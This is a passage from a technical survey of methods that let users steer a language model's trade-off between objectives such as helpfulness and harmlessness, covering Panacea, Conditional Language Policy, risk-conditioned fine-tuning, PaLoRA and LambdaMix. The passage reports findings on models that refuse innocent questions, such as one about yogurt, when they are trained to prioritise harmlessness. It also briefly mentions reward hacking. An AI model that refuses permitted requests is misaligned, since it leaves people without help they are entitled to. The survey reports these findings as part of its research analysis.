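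The matrix u₉v₉ᵀ has rank one, so its output always lies along u₉. Each objective therefore controls one rank-one direction per weight matrix. A model with the dimensions of Llama-7B has 224 matrices to adapt, so at m = 2 a change of λ resets 448 numbers. With k = 8, the adapter has about 25 million trained parameters, and about 5 million of them belong to the preference directions that those numbers scale.

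Because λ enters only as a multiplier, the weights change in a straight line as λ changes. For two objectives,

W(λ) = λ₁W(1, 0) + λ₂W(0, 1)

Panacea averages the weights of its corner models, as Rewarded Soups does. But each of Panacea's corner models has only one direction of its own per matrix, and Panacea also uses the averages during training.

Strictly speaking, the entries in Σ are not singular values, because the learned entries in Panacea can become negative and AdaLoRA's penalty encourages, but doesn't guarantee, that the columns of U and V stay at right angles. Each entry can still act as an adjustable strength for one direction.

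### Training and use

At the start, s and the shared entries σ₁ to σ_k are zero, while U and V contain small random values. As with ordinary LoRA, the adapter therefore adds nothing at first. The first update can change only s and the shared entries, because the zeros in Σ make the gradients of U and V zero. Later updates can also change U and V.

Each training step follows the same pattern as for a Pareto HyperNetwork, except that the program copies λ into Σ in every adapted matrix instead of generating weights from λ. The program samples the corners of the simplex with extra probability and updates U, V, s and the shared entries.

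Sampling the corners more often ties each direction to its objective. At λ = (1, 0), the entry for harmlessness is zero, so the harmlessness direction has no effect and receives no update, and the helpfulness direction trains only on helpfulness. At λ = (0.5, 0.5), both directions train on the same combined score, so nothing distinguishes their roles. Lee and colleagues object that any sampling rule fixed in advance can undersample the hardest weightings, which differ between pairs of objectives.

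The performance measure depends on the type of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Each objective has its own examples, and the measure is the log-probability the model assigns to them. In DPO, each objective has its own labelled pairs, and the measure is the DPO loss with its sign reversed. In RLHF, each objective has its own reward model, and training maximises J_λ. Reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Zhong and colleagues prove that this doesn't affect the optimal model, even for a weighted sum of several rewards.

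Zhong and colleagues combine the measures by linear scalarisation in most experiments. The alternative is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which is designed to reduce the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal value. With λ = (0.8, 0.2) and shortfalls of 1 and 3, the weighted shortfalls are 0.8 and 0.6, so the next update works only on the first objective. The natural ideal value for SFT and DPO is zero. The highest possible reward is harder to determine, and they found Tchebycheff scalarisation less suitable for RLHF.

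To serve a user, the operator copies the user's λ into every Σ and runs the model. The published code keeps the adapter separate from W₀, so λ can change between requests without further training.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The first experiments used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, because ready-made chat models had extensive safety training and were hard to steer towards answering hazardous requests. So these results don't show how well Panacea works on the safety-trained chat models that companies usually deploy.

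The training data came from BeaverTails, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhong and colleagues show that RLHF on pooled judgements of which response is "better" would optimise the average of the labellers' weightings. If half the labellers weight the two objectives at (0.8, 0.2) and half at (0.2, 0.8), the model is optimised for (0.5, 0.5), which matches no labeller's preference. The argument assumes that labellers agree on each objective taken separately.

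Zhong and colleagues tested each method at 11 weightings, in steps of 0.1. The Rewarded Soups adapters had rank 9, one more than Panacea's eight shared directions. The table also includes runs at 21 weightings with conciseness as a third objective. Each cell gives the Rewarded Soups result first and the Panacea result second, and all results use linear scalarisation.

| Objectives | Model and training | Hypervolume | Weighted score | Sparsity | Spacing |
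|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Llama 1, RLHF | 517 / 915 | 11.26 / 14.27 | 7393 / 2759 | 330 / 207 |
| 2 | Llama 2, RLHF | 519 / 840 | 8.59 / 14.68 | 890 / 5333 | 90 / 276 |
| 2 | Llama 1, DPO | 0.319 / 0.322 | 0.632 / 0.639 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 2.88 / 2.51 |
| 2 | Llama 2, DPO | 0.318 / 0.337 | 0.641 / 0.653 | 0.73 / 0.36 | 3.24 / 3.12 |
| 3 | Llama 2, RLHF | 13,519 / 17,097 | 5.37 / 9.19 | 212 / 48 | 65.2 / 65.8 |
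| 3 | Llama 2, DPO | 0.171 / 0.177 | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.10 / 0.06 | 1.98 / 2.45 |

The weighted score is the λ-weighted sum of the scores, averaged over all the weightings. Higher values are better for this and for hypervolume. Sparsity is the average squared distance between neighbouring points on the front, and spacing measures how much the distance to the nearest neighbour varies from point to point. Zhong and colleagues treat lower values of both as better.

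With RLHF and two objectives, Panacea's hypervolume was 77% higher on Llama 1 and 62% higher on Llama 2. The Llama 2 comparison is the most reliable, because Zhong and colleagues repeated it with three random seeds and ran all the other experiments only once. Panacea's front was better with every seed.

With DPO, the advantage almost disappears. On Llama 1, the difference in hypervolume is under 1%, and Panacea with Tchebycheff scalarisation scored 0.317, slightly below Rewarded Soups. On Llama 2 it scored 0.334, above Rewarded Soups but below linear scalarisation. The DPO scores are accuracies, the share of labelled pairs for which training has favoured the preferred response. On Llama 1, the weighted scores mean Panacea was right about 63.9% of the time and Rewarded Soups 63.2%. One run per method can't establish a difference that small. As with COS-DPO, this measure tests whether a model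 can rank existing responses, not whether it can write good ones.

Rewarded Soups had better (lower) sparsity and spacing than Panacea with RLHF on Llama 2, and better spacing in both three-objective runs. With DPO, it also did better than the Tchebycheff version of Panacea on spacing on both models and on sparsity on Llama 1. But both measures also shrink when the whole front is short, and a model whose outputs didn't change with λ would score zero on each. Lower values are therefore weak evidence of a better front, including Panacea's in the other runs.

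The Rewarded Soups baseline may have been weaker than necessary, because Zhong and colleagues average U, Σ and V separately and then multiply the averages, instead of averaging the weight updates. For example, if each factor were a single number, one training run could end with factors of 1, 1 and 1, and another with −1, 1 and −1. Both produce an update of 1, so the average update is also 1. But the averaged factors are 0, 1 and 0, whose product is 0. Runs that start from the same random values are less likely to end with such different factors, so it is unclear how much this affected the results.

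Zhong and colleagues also used RLHF to train 11 separate Llama 1 models, one for each weighting. Researchers often treat the performance of this compute-heavy approach as an upper limit, since each model only has to fit one weighting. Panacea nevertheless produced a better and smoother front. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning one objective helped with the other, which resembles Navon and colleagues' explanation of why their hypernetworks succeeded.

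Another possible reason is that the separate models hadn't reached their own optimum. A fully trained separate model should be hard to beat on the exact objective it optimises, and Panacea's adapter has only slightly more capacity. The fronts also show rewards without the KL penalty, so a model that moved further from its starting point could look better than one that stayed close. The comparison is good evidence that Panacea can compete with separate training under the same conditions, but a single run doesn't show that sharing parameters is better in general.

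In the paper's examples, behaviour changes with λ, but not in proportion to it. Zhong and colleagues asked the Panacea model how cars get stolen. It refused to answer with all the weight on harmlessness, listed several methods with 75% on harmlessness, and gave more detail at an even weighting. With all the weight on helpfulness, it gave further methods and advice on prevention. Most of the shift from refusing to answering happened between 100% and 75% weight on harmlessness.

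Some improvements didn't depend on λ. Both helpfulness and harmlessness scores were higher than before training at the weightings that Zhong and colleagues plotted. This fits the adapter's division into shared and preference-specific directions, since the shared ones can learn whatever improves both objectives.

### From three objectives to ten

Conciseness, the third objective in the table, is easier to measure than the other two. In the RLHF run, a response of up to 50 tokens received the maximum reward of 4 and lost one point for every further 50 tokens, so a 200-token response received 1. In the DPO run, the shorter response in each pair was preferred. With RLHF, most of the Rewarded Soups results bunched together in one corner of the score space, while Panacea's were more evenly spread. Panacea's hypervolume was 26% higher than that of Rewarded Soups with RLHF and about 4% higher with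 DPO, so its advantage was again larger with RLHF.

To test larger numbers of objectives, Zhong and colleagues switched to using writing styles as the objectives: humorous, philosophical, sycophantic, helpful, concise, creative, formal, expert, pleasant and uplifting. They prompted the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer the Alpaca instructions in each style, then used supervised fine-tuning to train the same model on its own responses. The scores are losses on test responses in each style, so a low loss means the model assigns high probability to responses in that style. The table again gives Rewarded Soups first and Panacea second.

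| Styles | Weightings tested | Hypervolume | Average weighted loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 0.29 / 0.50 | 0.58 / 0.42 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.14 / 0.38 | 0.65 / 0.43 |
| 5 | 126 | 0.08 / 0.33 | 0.66 / 0.42 |
| 10 | 715 | 0.01 / 0.12 | 0.66 / 0.47 |

Panacea also had lower sparsity and spacing in all four experiments. Zhong and colleagues describe its advantage with ten styles as an order of magnitude. That is true of hypervolume, but volumes in ten dimensions magnify small differences. Making each side of a ten-dimensional box 28% longer multiplies its volume by about twelve. The average weighted loss gives a better idea of the size of the improvement. Panacea's was 29% lower, which is still a substantial gain.

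The ten-style test used 715 weightings, but the weights came in steps of 0.25, so no weighting could include more than four styles. Zhong and colleagues therefore never tested an even balance of all ten. They report no sign that performance levels off at ten objectives, although Panacea's average loss rose from 0.42 with five styles to 0.47 with ten. That rise is hard to interpret because the two tests used different grids of weightings.

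A low weighted loss also doesn't require the model to blend styles. If a user gives equal weight to humorous and formal answers, the model with the lowest possible loss picks one of the two styles at random for each answer, with equal probability. The paper does include some blended answers. When Zhong and colleagues asked for the sum of the numbers from 1 to 10, with equal weight on humour and helpfulness, the model made jokes throughout the calculation and got the correct answer of 55. But we can't tell from the loss how often the model blended styles like this.

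The styles were also easy to learn. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written all the training examples, so it could already produce each style when asked. Training only had to connect these abilities to λ. Goals such as accuracy and safety might require new abilities or conflict more with each other, so ten such goals would be a harder test.

### Which parts of the design matter

Zhong and colleagues tested some of their design choices one at a time on the helpfulness and harmlessness task. First, they replaced the learned scaling factor s with a single fixed value for all matrices. Every value they tried, from 1 down to 0.00001, gave a much worse front. Their explanation is that the shared entries in Σ differ in size between matrices, so any fixed value makes the preference directions too strong in some matrices or too weak in others.

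This result probably reflects how easily the adapter trains, not what it can represent. If s is fixed, training can still strengthen a preference direction by making u₉ or v₉ longer, unless a penalty keeps their lengths near one. But that requires adjusting thousands of numbers together, whereas s is a single number that rescales all the preference directions in a matrix at once.

Zhong and colleagues then tried adapting only part of the model: the attention layers (which combine information from different positions in the text), the feed-forward layers (which process each position separately), the first ten layers, or the last ten. All except the last ten performed about as well as adapting everything. They chose to adapt every layer for capacity, but the results suggest that a smaller adapter would have been enough for two objectives. It is unclear why the last ten layers did worse, but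 λ may have to influence the early processing of a prompt, before the model has computed whether to refuse.

Panacea also tracks how the front changes during RLHF training. Harmlessness improved quickly at first and helpfulness later, until the front became broad and smooth. The paper suggests that sampling λ more often from regions where learning is slow could speed up training.

In another test, Zhong and colleagues multiplied the preference vector λ by a constant, which takes it outside the simplex. Panacea still gave sensible answers in the requested styles with λ multiplied by 8, while Rewarded Soups produced unreadable text with λ multiplied by 2. They chose these numbers because their Rewarded Soups adapter multiplies three averaged factors, so doubling each one makes the whole update eight times as large. The comparison is still easier for Panacea, because multiplying λ by 8 scales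 only its preference directions and not its eight shared ones, whereas the change to Rewarded Soups scales the entire adapter.

Every experiment used eight shared directions and one direction per objective. Zhong and colleagues justify such a small adapter with a preliminary test in which a rank-4 adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as full fine-tuning. That test shows that a few directions can be enough for one fixed goal, but not whether one direction per objective in each matrix is enough to separate a helpful model from a harmless one. A direct test would be to give each objective two or four directions and see whether the Pareto front improves.

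### Later tests of the broader claims

Zhong and colleagues concluded that one model can align with exponentially many human preferences. They supported this with a theorem about the ideal case, an argument about unseen weightings, and experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but no human judged the results. "Exponentially many" refers to how the number of possible weightings grows as objectives are added, and doesn't mean that the model has as many distinct and useful behaviors.

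Learned reward scores can also be misleading, because a model can score high on harmlessness with answers that almost nobody would prefer. Lee and colleagues found that some models trained to prioritise harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a separate reward model gave them low ones. The problem affected every method in that comparison, so it is not specific to Panacea.

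Lee and colleagues also tested their own implementation of Panacea on Llama 2 and BeaverTails, with five seeds and different reward models. This time Rewarded Soups had the higher hypervolume, at 8.79 against 7.72 for helpfulness and harmlessness, and 5.54 against 4.46 for helpfulness and humour. On a summarisation task, Panacea again had the lower hypervolume, but its average weighted score was the best of the five methods. Training took 20.4 GPU hours for Panacea and 18.5 for Rewarded Soups, so using a single shared model saved no GPU time with two objectives. It should save time with more objectives, because Rewarded Soups needs another training run for each one.

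These results and the 2024 experiments came from different settings, so they don't directly contradict each other. Lee and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0001, while Zhong and colleagues used 0.002 for RLHF, 20 times Lee's highest value. An adapter whose diagonal starts at zero may need large steps to start learning. Karouzos and Aletras, who also used a much lower learning rate, found that λ had little effect on Panacea's scores with newer models. Panacea's advantage over Rewarded Soups may therefore depend heavily on training settings. A rerun with the original learning rate would help show whether the weaker results come from Panacea's design or from poorly chosen settings.

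## What happens when whole sets of parameters are mixed by preference?

Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which Wang and colleagues developed at Google in 2024, gives each objective its own copy of a whole set of parameters, whereas Panacea gives each objective one direction in every weight matrix. The set can be anything from the last layer to the entire model. CLP averages the copies using the preference vector λ as weights, as in Rewarded Soups, and a separate number controls how much of the original model to mix back in. Wang and colleagues regard Panacea as one instance of this scheme.

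### The mixing formula

The developer first chooses which parameters to copy. CLP stores m versions of them, θ₁ to θ_m, one for each reward. It stores a single version of everything else, which all users share. To serve a user, it sets the chosen parameters to

θ(λ, α) = (1 − μ)(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_mθ_m) + μθ_ref

where θ_ref stands for the values of the same parameters in the original model, and α is the weight on staying close to that model. Training maximises the average of

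(1 − α)(λ₁r₁ + … + λ_mr_m) − α · KL

At α = 1, the objective depends only on closeness to the original model. For α < 1, dividing it by 1 − α gives the usual objective J_λ with β = α/(1 − α).

The mixing weight μ increases with α but isn't equal to it:

μ = (α − α_min) / (α(1 − α_min))

Here α_min is the smallest available α, which was 0.01 in the experiments. At α = 0.01, μ is 0 and the original parameters are not used. At α = 0.02, μ is already about 0.5, and at α = 0.1 it is 0.91.

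This steep rise follows from the KL penalty. For each response, the best possible model's log-probability equals the original model's plus (1 − α)/α times the reward, plus a constant shared by all responses. The multiplier is 99 at α = 0.01 and 49 at α = 0.02, so doubling α roughly halves the distance from the original model. COS-DPO's temperature formula relies on the same relationship. The relationship is exact for log-probabilities, but CLP applies it to parameters, where it is not guaranteed to hold. Wang and colleagues still found that it gave more control than setting μ = α.

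The averaging happens once, before the model starts to answer, so it doesn't slow generation.

### One training step

A training step goes as follows:

1. Draw 32 prompts, one preference vector λ and one value of α.
2. Mix the copies using the formula, and put the result into the model.
3. Have the mixed model write a response to each prompt.
4. Score each response with every reward, combine the scores using the same λ and α, and subtract the KL penalty.
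5. Compare each combined score with the score that a second network predicted for that prompt. Make responses that beat the prediction more likely and the others less likely.

All the copies start identical to the original parameters, so λ has no effect at first. The copies diverge because each one receives a different share of every update. If g is the update computed for the mixed parameters, copy i receives (1 − μ)λᵢg, while the shared parameters receive their full update.

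Suppose μ = 0 and λ = (0.8, 0.2). The first copy moves by 0.8g and the second by 0.2g. The mixed parameters then move by 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of g for a user with this weighting, but by only 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 of g for a user with the opposite weighting. Each step therefore mostly affects users with similar priorities. These figures assume plain gradient steps, whereas the optimiser Wang and colleagues used also rescales the steps. A model that reads preference weights from the prompt lacks this built-in separation and must learn to treat "0.8" differently from "0.2".

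If the copies cover the whole model and μ = 0, the formula is the same as that of Rewarded Soups, but CLP trains at the mixed points, while Rewarded Soups trains only the endpoints. In the two-parameter example from Xie and colleagues, averaging separately trained endpoints scored −3.5 at an even weighting, against a best possible −2.6. If CLP trains the two endpoints on weightings drawn uniformly, with no KL penalty, they end up at about (1, 0.27) and (3, −1.18). Their average, (2, −0.45), scores −2.65.

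CLP gets close to the optimum at intermediate weightings by giving up some reward at the extremes. It earns −0.53 with all the weight on the first reward and −0.13 with all the weight on the second, while Rewarded Soups earns the maximum of 0 in both cases. The mixed parameters have to lie on a straight line, but the best parameters for different weightings lie on a curve, so no choice of endpoints is optimal for every weighting.

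### Three versions, tested on news summaries

Wang and colleagues tested three versions of CLP that copy different parameters. Full CLP copies every parameter, so it stores one complete model per reward. Attention CLP copies only the attention layers. Logit CLP copies only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token.

Most of the experiments used XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The summarising model was usually T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. There were three rewards:

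- ROUGE measures how closely a summary's wording matches a human-written one.
- NLI (natural language inference) is a learned model that estimates whether the article supports the summary.
- TLDR is a learned model of summary quality, trained on human judgements.

ROUGE and TLDR tend to favour long, detailed summaries, and NLI favours short ones. Wang and colleagues rescaled all three to run from about 0 to 1.

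The two baselines were Rewarded Soups and a single model trained on the same range of weightings, but with the weights written at the start of the prompt. The prompt repeated each weight five times because repetition helped the model attend to it. Every method had 30,000 training steps in total, which Rewarded Soups divided equally between its separate models.

With two rewards, all the methods trained on mixed weightings, including prompting, mostly outperformed Rewarded Soups. But only full and attention CLP also produced wide, evenly spaced Pareto fronts. The results for logit CLP and prompting bunched together, so changing λ made little difference. Wang and colleagues found this pattern for both pairs of rewards they tested, NLI with ROUGE and NLI with TLDR.

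One of the sample articles is about Dave Cash, a disc jockey who began his career in Canada 50 years earlier. With 80% of the weight on NLI and 20% on ROUGE, full CLP wrote only that a radio DJ had marked the anniversary of his first broadcast. With the weights reversed, it gave his name as "Kenny Cash" and placed his first show on Radio London. Both details are wrong, and Kenny is another DJ in the article. In this case, more weight on factual support produced a vaguer summary with fewer errors. Logit CLP's summary was the same at all three weightings shown, and prompting's was the same at the two most extreme weightings.

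The three-reward experiment compared the methods at 13 weightings. Rewarded Soups did best at the corners, where it uses a model trained on a single reward, and full CLP did better at every weighting in between. The two-parameter example showed the same pattern. A user who cares about only one objective is therefore better off with a model trained for that objective.

Attention CLP was competitive with full CLP and had a fifth of the memory overhead. With three rewards, full CLP stores two extra models' worth of parameters, while attention CLP stores about 0.4 of a model extra. It also takes less storage than Rewarded Soups, which needs all three models. Wang and colleagues consider attention CLP the best compromise between control and size. They also note that the location of the copied parameters matters as well as their number. Copying the final layer may have given so little control because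 that layer acts only after the rest of the network has processed the text.

### Training time, model size and an outside judge

Full and attention CLP responded clearly to λ after 10,000 training steps. Prompting took 60,000 steps to become steerable, and even after 90,000 its front was narrower than full CLP's. Adding the weights to the prompt in full CLP widened the front slightly for NLI and ROUGE but made little difference for NLI and TLDR.

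With NLI and TLDR as the rewards, prompting's front collapsed to a single point on a 60-million-parameter model but was much wider on a 770-million-parameter one. Full and attention CLP gave good control at both sizes. Some of CLP's advantage over prompting may therefore come from testing on models too small to interpret numbers in a prompt. But Karouzos and Aletras found more reversals with prompting even on a 9-billion-parameter model, so a larger model doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

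Wang and colleagues also ran a larger test on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with 3 billion parameters and reward models with 11 billion. Full and attention CLP again mostly outperformed the baselines and responded smoothly to λ, while logit CLP's results clustered in a small region. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three ways of sampling λ, and the choice affected how wide the fronts were. Even this model is small by 2026 standards, and all of these experiments involved summarisation, so they don't show how CLP handles a conflict such as the one between helpfulness and harmlessness.

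The scores so far come from the same rewards that the models learned to maximise. As a separate check, Wang and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare summaries that 770-million-parameter models wrote for 2,000 XSum articles. For each article, Gemini chose the more concise of two summaries written with 80% of the weight on NLI, and the better and more comprehensive of two written with 80% on TLDR. They presented each pair in both orders, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. The table gives CLP's lead in win rate, in percentage points.

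| Version | Lead over prompting | Lead over Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|
| Full CLP | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Attention CLP | 16.5 | 9.5 |
| Logit CLP | about even | −3.1 |

Attention CLP did better than full CLP here, even though it copied only the first 12 of the model's 24 attention layers, so copying more parameters doesn't always help. The comparison is fairly good evidence that λ changes how long and detailed the summaries are. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because NLI is meant to reward factual support, whereas the Gemini evaluation measured conciseness.

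### Adjusting the KL penalty

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues fixed the reward at 90% NLI and 10% ROUGE and let the user vary only α. They included some ROUGE to limit reward hacking. With a single fixed reward there is only one copy to mix, so the formula becomes

θ(α) = (1 − μ)θ₁ + μθ_ref

For full CLP, the formula moves the parameters along a straight line from the trained model to the original one, reaching the original exactly at α = 1. Attention CLP does not recover the original model at α = 1, because the formula restores only the attention layers and the shared parameters have changed during training.

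The comparison was with DeRA (decoding-time realignment), which Wang and colleagues considered the best existing method for this task. DeRA keeps two complete models, the original and one trained at α_min. For every token, it runs both and averages their scores for the possible next tokens, using the same μ. The formula for μ is better justified for DeRA, because DeRA mixes log-probabilities, and the result would be optimal if the trained model were optimal at α_min.

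Full and attention CLP matched DeRA closely and moved evenly from the original model to the heavily trained one, but logit CLP did not. CLP also generated text about twice as fast as DeRA, since it runs one model per token instead of two. But DeRA needs no special training, so an operator can apply it to an existing model.

### Conditioning on risk

Settings other than λ and the KL weight can also control a mixture of parameters. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) let the user choose how much the model should guard against its worst responses.

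Ordinary training maximises the average score, so many good responses can make up for a rare terrible one. Suppose a model's ten responses to a prompt score 9, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7, 3 and −5. Their average of 6.4 is higher than that of a model that always scores 6. But its worst two responses average −1, compared with 6 for the steadier model. The average of the worst fraction q of responses is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and q is the risk level. Maximising CVaR at a low q discourages rare terrible responses, while q = 1 gives ordinary training.

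Sorting responses and training only on the worst ones is one way to improve CVaR. Liu and colleagues use an equivalent formula that is easier to optimise:

CVaR_q = max over t of { t − (1/q) · E[max(t − G, 0)] }

Here G is a response's reward after the KL penalty, and t is a threshold. In the example, q = 0.2 and t = 5. The two worst responses fall short of t by 2 and 10, so the average shortfall over all ten responses is 1.2. The formula gives 5 − 1.2/0.2 = −1, as before. A small network learns to predict a suitable t from the prompt and the risk level. All responses above t count equally, and those below it are penalized more when q is lower.

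The user's q has to set the model's parameters, but a single number can't serve directly as the weights for several copies. Its effect on training is also far from linear, especially when q is small. So Liu and colleagues add a small gating network, which turns q into five positive weights that sum to one. These weights mix five low-rank adapters in each of the chosen attention matrices:

W(q) = W₀ + m₁(q)B₁A₁ + … + m₅(q)B₅A₅

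with a constant that scales the adapters left out here. Unlike CLP's copies, no adapter belongs to a particular objective or risk level, and training decides what each one does. For the smallest model tested, Pythia-70M, the adapters and gate added about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

Liu and colleagues trained the model with q set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, then tested it at levels in between. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses and averaged the scores of the worst fraction q. The table shows the results for Pythia-70M on a safety task, where a higher score means less harmful responses.

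| Method | q = 0.2 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| A separate model trained for each tested level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| One model trained only at q = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Mixed outputs of the two nearest models | 7.20 | 8.08 | 8.45 | 8.54 |
| Risk level in the prompt, no training | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |

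One conditioned model nearly matched separate models at levels it was not trained on. The differences were much smaller than the variation between training runs, about 0.2. Mixing the outputs of separately trained models, as DeRA does, was clearly worse at every level.

But the model trained only at q = 0.1 did almost as well as the conditioned one at every level, so this task offers little reason to change q. Raising q does make the model less cautious. When Liu and colleagues raised the requested level from 0.16 to 0.46, the score for the worst 20% of responses fell from 8.55 to 6.12. The user gets almost nothing in return, at least by this measure. That may be because the task scores only harmlessness, so the scores wouldn't reflect any helpfulness that a cautious model might lose.

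Control was more useful in a second task, where the model had to complete film reviews in a positive tone. At q = 0.8, the conditioned model scored 0.90 and the model trained at q = 0.1 scored 0.79. At q = 0.2, the conditioned model scored 0.67 and a model trained at q = 0.9 scored 0.29. No single fixed model did well at both high and low q. Scores on this task varied by about 0.2 between training runs, so only the gap at q = 0.2 is convincing.

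Liu and colleagues also varied the number of adapters. With only one, the average score on the safety task was 7.6% lower than with five. The gate always gives a single adapter a weight of 1, so the risk level has no effect on the model. The drop therefore roughly indicates what conditioning adds, although a single adapter also has less capacity. Using 16 adapters improved the score by only 0.4%, and 32 made it slightly worse.

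They also prove a bound for risk levels between those used in training. The shortfall from the best possible score is at most ε + 2Lh, where ε is the largest shortfall at the training levels, h is the widest gap between neighbouring levels, and L limits how quickly scores can change with q. L is at least the full range of possible scores divided by the lowest level. With h = 0.2 and a lowest level of 0.1, 2Lh is at least four times that range. The bound is therefore larger than any possible shortfall in these experiments, so the evidence for intermediate levels comes from the measured scores.

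Larger models scored similarly. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the conditioned model scored 8.68 on the safety task at q = 0.2 and 9.44 at q = 0.8, again close to separately trained models. Although Llama has more than 100 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, it scored only slightly higher, most likely because the scorer detects harmful content but is largely insensitive to other differences in answer quality. Attention conditioning was only slightly better than final-layer conditioning on both Pythia-70M and a 2.8-billion-parameter version, whereas in CLP the difference was large. So the best place to put the adjustable parameters may depend on what the user is adjusting.

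## What is gained by training one low-rank adapter per objective together?

Giving each objective its own low-rank adapter is a compromise between CLP's larger copies and Panacea's single directions. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this in PaLoRA, which they developed for image recognition and presented at ICLR in 2025. In November 2026, Karouzos and Aletras applied the same structure to reinforcement learning for language models in LambdaMix. Both methods train all the adapters together, in the kinds of mixtures that users will later request.

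### A shared network with an adapter for each task

The full copies of the network that PaMaL trains for each task resemble each other, so much of their storage is redundant. PaLoRA keeps one shared network W and uses a low-rank adapter for whatever is particular to each task:

W(λ) = W + (α/r)(λ₁B₁A₁ + … + λ_mB_mA_m)

Here r is the rank of each adapter, and α is a constant that sets the adapters' overall strength (unrelated to CLP's α). The same λ weights the task losses, so an adapter's influence grows with the weight on its own task.

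PaLoRA normally trains W along with the adapters. W contributes fully at every weighting, whereas λ scales each adapter's contribution and therefore its share of each update. Dimitriadis and colleagues intend W to learn features that every task can use, and the adapters to learn more specialised ones. To encourage this, they begin training with balanced weightings and later move towards the corners of the simplex.

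With two tasks, it helps to write λ as (½ + d, ½ − d), where d runs from −½ to ½. The formula then becomes

W(λ) = W + (α/r) · ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂) + (α/r) · d(B₁A₁ − B₂A₂)

Only the last term depends on the user. Every user's model includes the average of the two adapters, and λ changes the model only by scaling the difference between them. If training makes the adapters identical, λ has no effect. The difference can have rank up to 2r, while the user-dependent part of Panacea's update has rank at most 2. As in Panacea and Rewarded Soups, the weights move along a straight line as λ changes.

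To check whether the adapters specialise, Dimitriadis and colleagues tried weightings outside the simplex on a classifier for pairs of overlapping digits. Setting λ = (−1, 1) subtracts the first task's adapter. This notably damaged performance on the first digit and affected the second less, which shows that the adapters contain task-specific information. But the network also did badly at λ = (0, 0), which removes both adapters, so W is not a complete general-purpose model on its own. This is probably because W is never used alone during training, when the adapters' weights always sum to one.

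### Street scenes and indoor scenes

On the digit task, PaLoRA's rank-1 adapters added 12.5% to the basic network's parameter count, and its accuracy was 96.55% on one digit and 95.39% on the other. PaMaL doubled the parameter count and scored 96.17% and 95.32%. These accuracies are close, given that results varied by up to 0.27 points between training runs.

Dimitriadis and colleagues ran a harder test on CityScapes, a collection of street photographs. They trained SegNet, an image network with more than 25 million parameters, to label the objects in each photograph and estimate how far away they were. The adapters had rank 4. In the table, "overlap" measures how well the labelled regions match the true ones, so higher is better.

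| Method | Extra parameters | Overlap | Absolute depth error | Relative depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | a second network | 70.96 | 0.0141 | 38.6 |
| One network, linear scalarisation | none | 70.12 | 0.0192 | 124.1 |
| COSMOS | under 1% | 69.78 | 0.0539 | 136.6 |
| PaMaL | 100% | 70.35 | 0.0141 | 54.5 |
| PaLoRA | 4.2% | 71.11 | 0.0140 | 51.3 |

PaLoRA did slightly better than PaMaL on every measure, with 23.8 times less parameter overhead. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three tasks, PaLoRA's overhead was 6.3%, 31.7 times less than PaMaL's 200%. Its overlap score was also higher, at 38.27 against 33.94.

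PaLoRA saves parameters but not computation, because training ran the network at five weightings for every batch of street scenes. Part of the large gain over linear scalarisation may also come from a separate algorithm that balances the tasks' gradients, which Dimitriadis and colleagues used for both sets of scenes because it gave better results. One score per task also can't show how much the model responds to λ.

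Rank made little difference on CityScapes. With ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8, overlap stayed between 71.44 and 71.64, and depth error followed no clear trend. A rank-1 adapter gives each task one direction per layer, as Panacea does, so a single direction can be enough. However, the network's shared weights were also trained on the tasks, while most language-model methods freeze those weights.

PaLoRA can also start from a trained network and update only the adapters, which is closer to how developers fine-tune language models. On CityScapes, this turned a single trained solution into a front of solutions around it in five epochs, or 5% of the original training time. On the digit task, a larger α widened the front.

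### One LambdaMix update

LambdaMix keeps the language model frozen and gives each objective a rank-8 adapter. Its training method builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which judges each response against other responses to the same prompt. An update goes as follows:

1. Choose a preference vector λ.
2. Mix the adapters in the proportions given by λ.
3. Have the mixed model write eight responses to each of eight prompts.
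4. Score every response on both objectives.
5. Standardise each reward within each group of eight: subtract the group's average and divide by its standard deviation.
6. Add up the standardised rewards, weighting them by the same λ.
7. Standardise these sums across the batch.
8. Adjust the adapters to make responses with high results more likely and those with low results less likely, with a KL penalty.

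Step 5 prevents the reward with the largest scale from dominating. Suppose three responses score 5, 6 and 7 for helpfulness and 18, 8 and −2 for harmlessness, and λ puts 80% of the weight on helpfulness. The raw weighted sums are 7.6, 6.4 and 5.2, so training would favour the least helpful response. After standardisation, the helpfulness scores are −1, 0 and 1, and the harmlessness scores are 1, 0 and −1. The weighted sums are now −0.6, 0 and 0.6, so training would favour the most helpful response, as the user wanted.

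The step of standardising each reward separately comes from *GDPO* (2026). Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first and standardises the total, which can hide the difference between, say, a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format. In tool-calling experiments, where a model has to call other software, separate standardisation improved both correctness and formatting.

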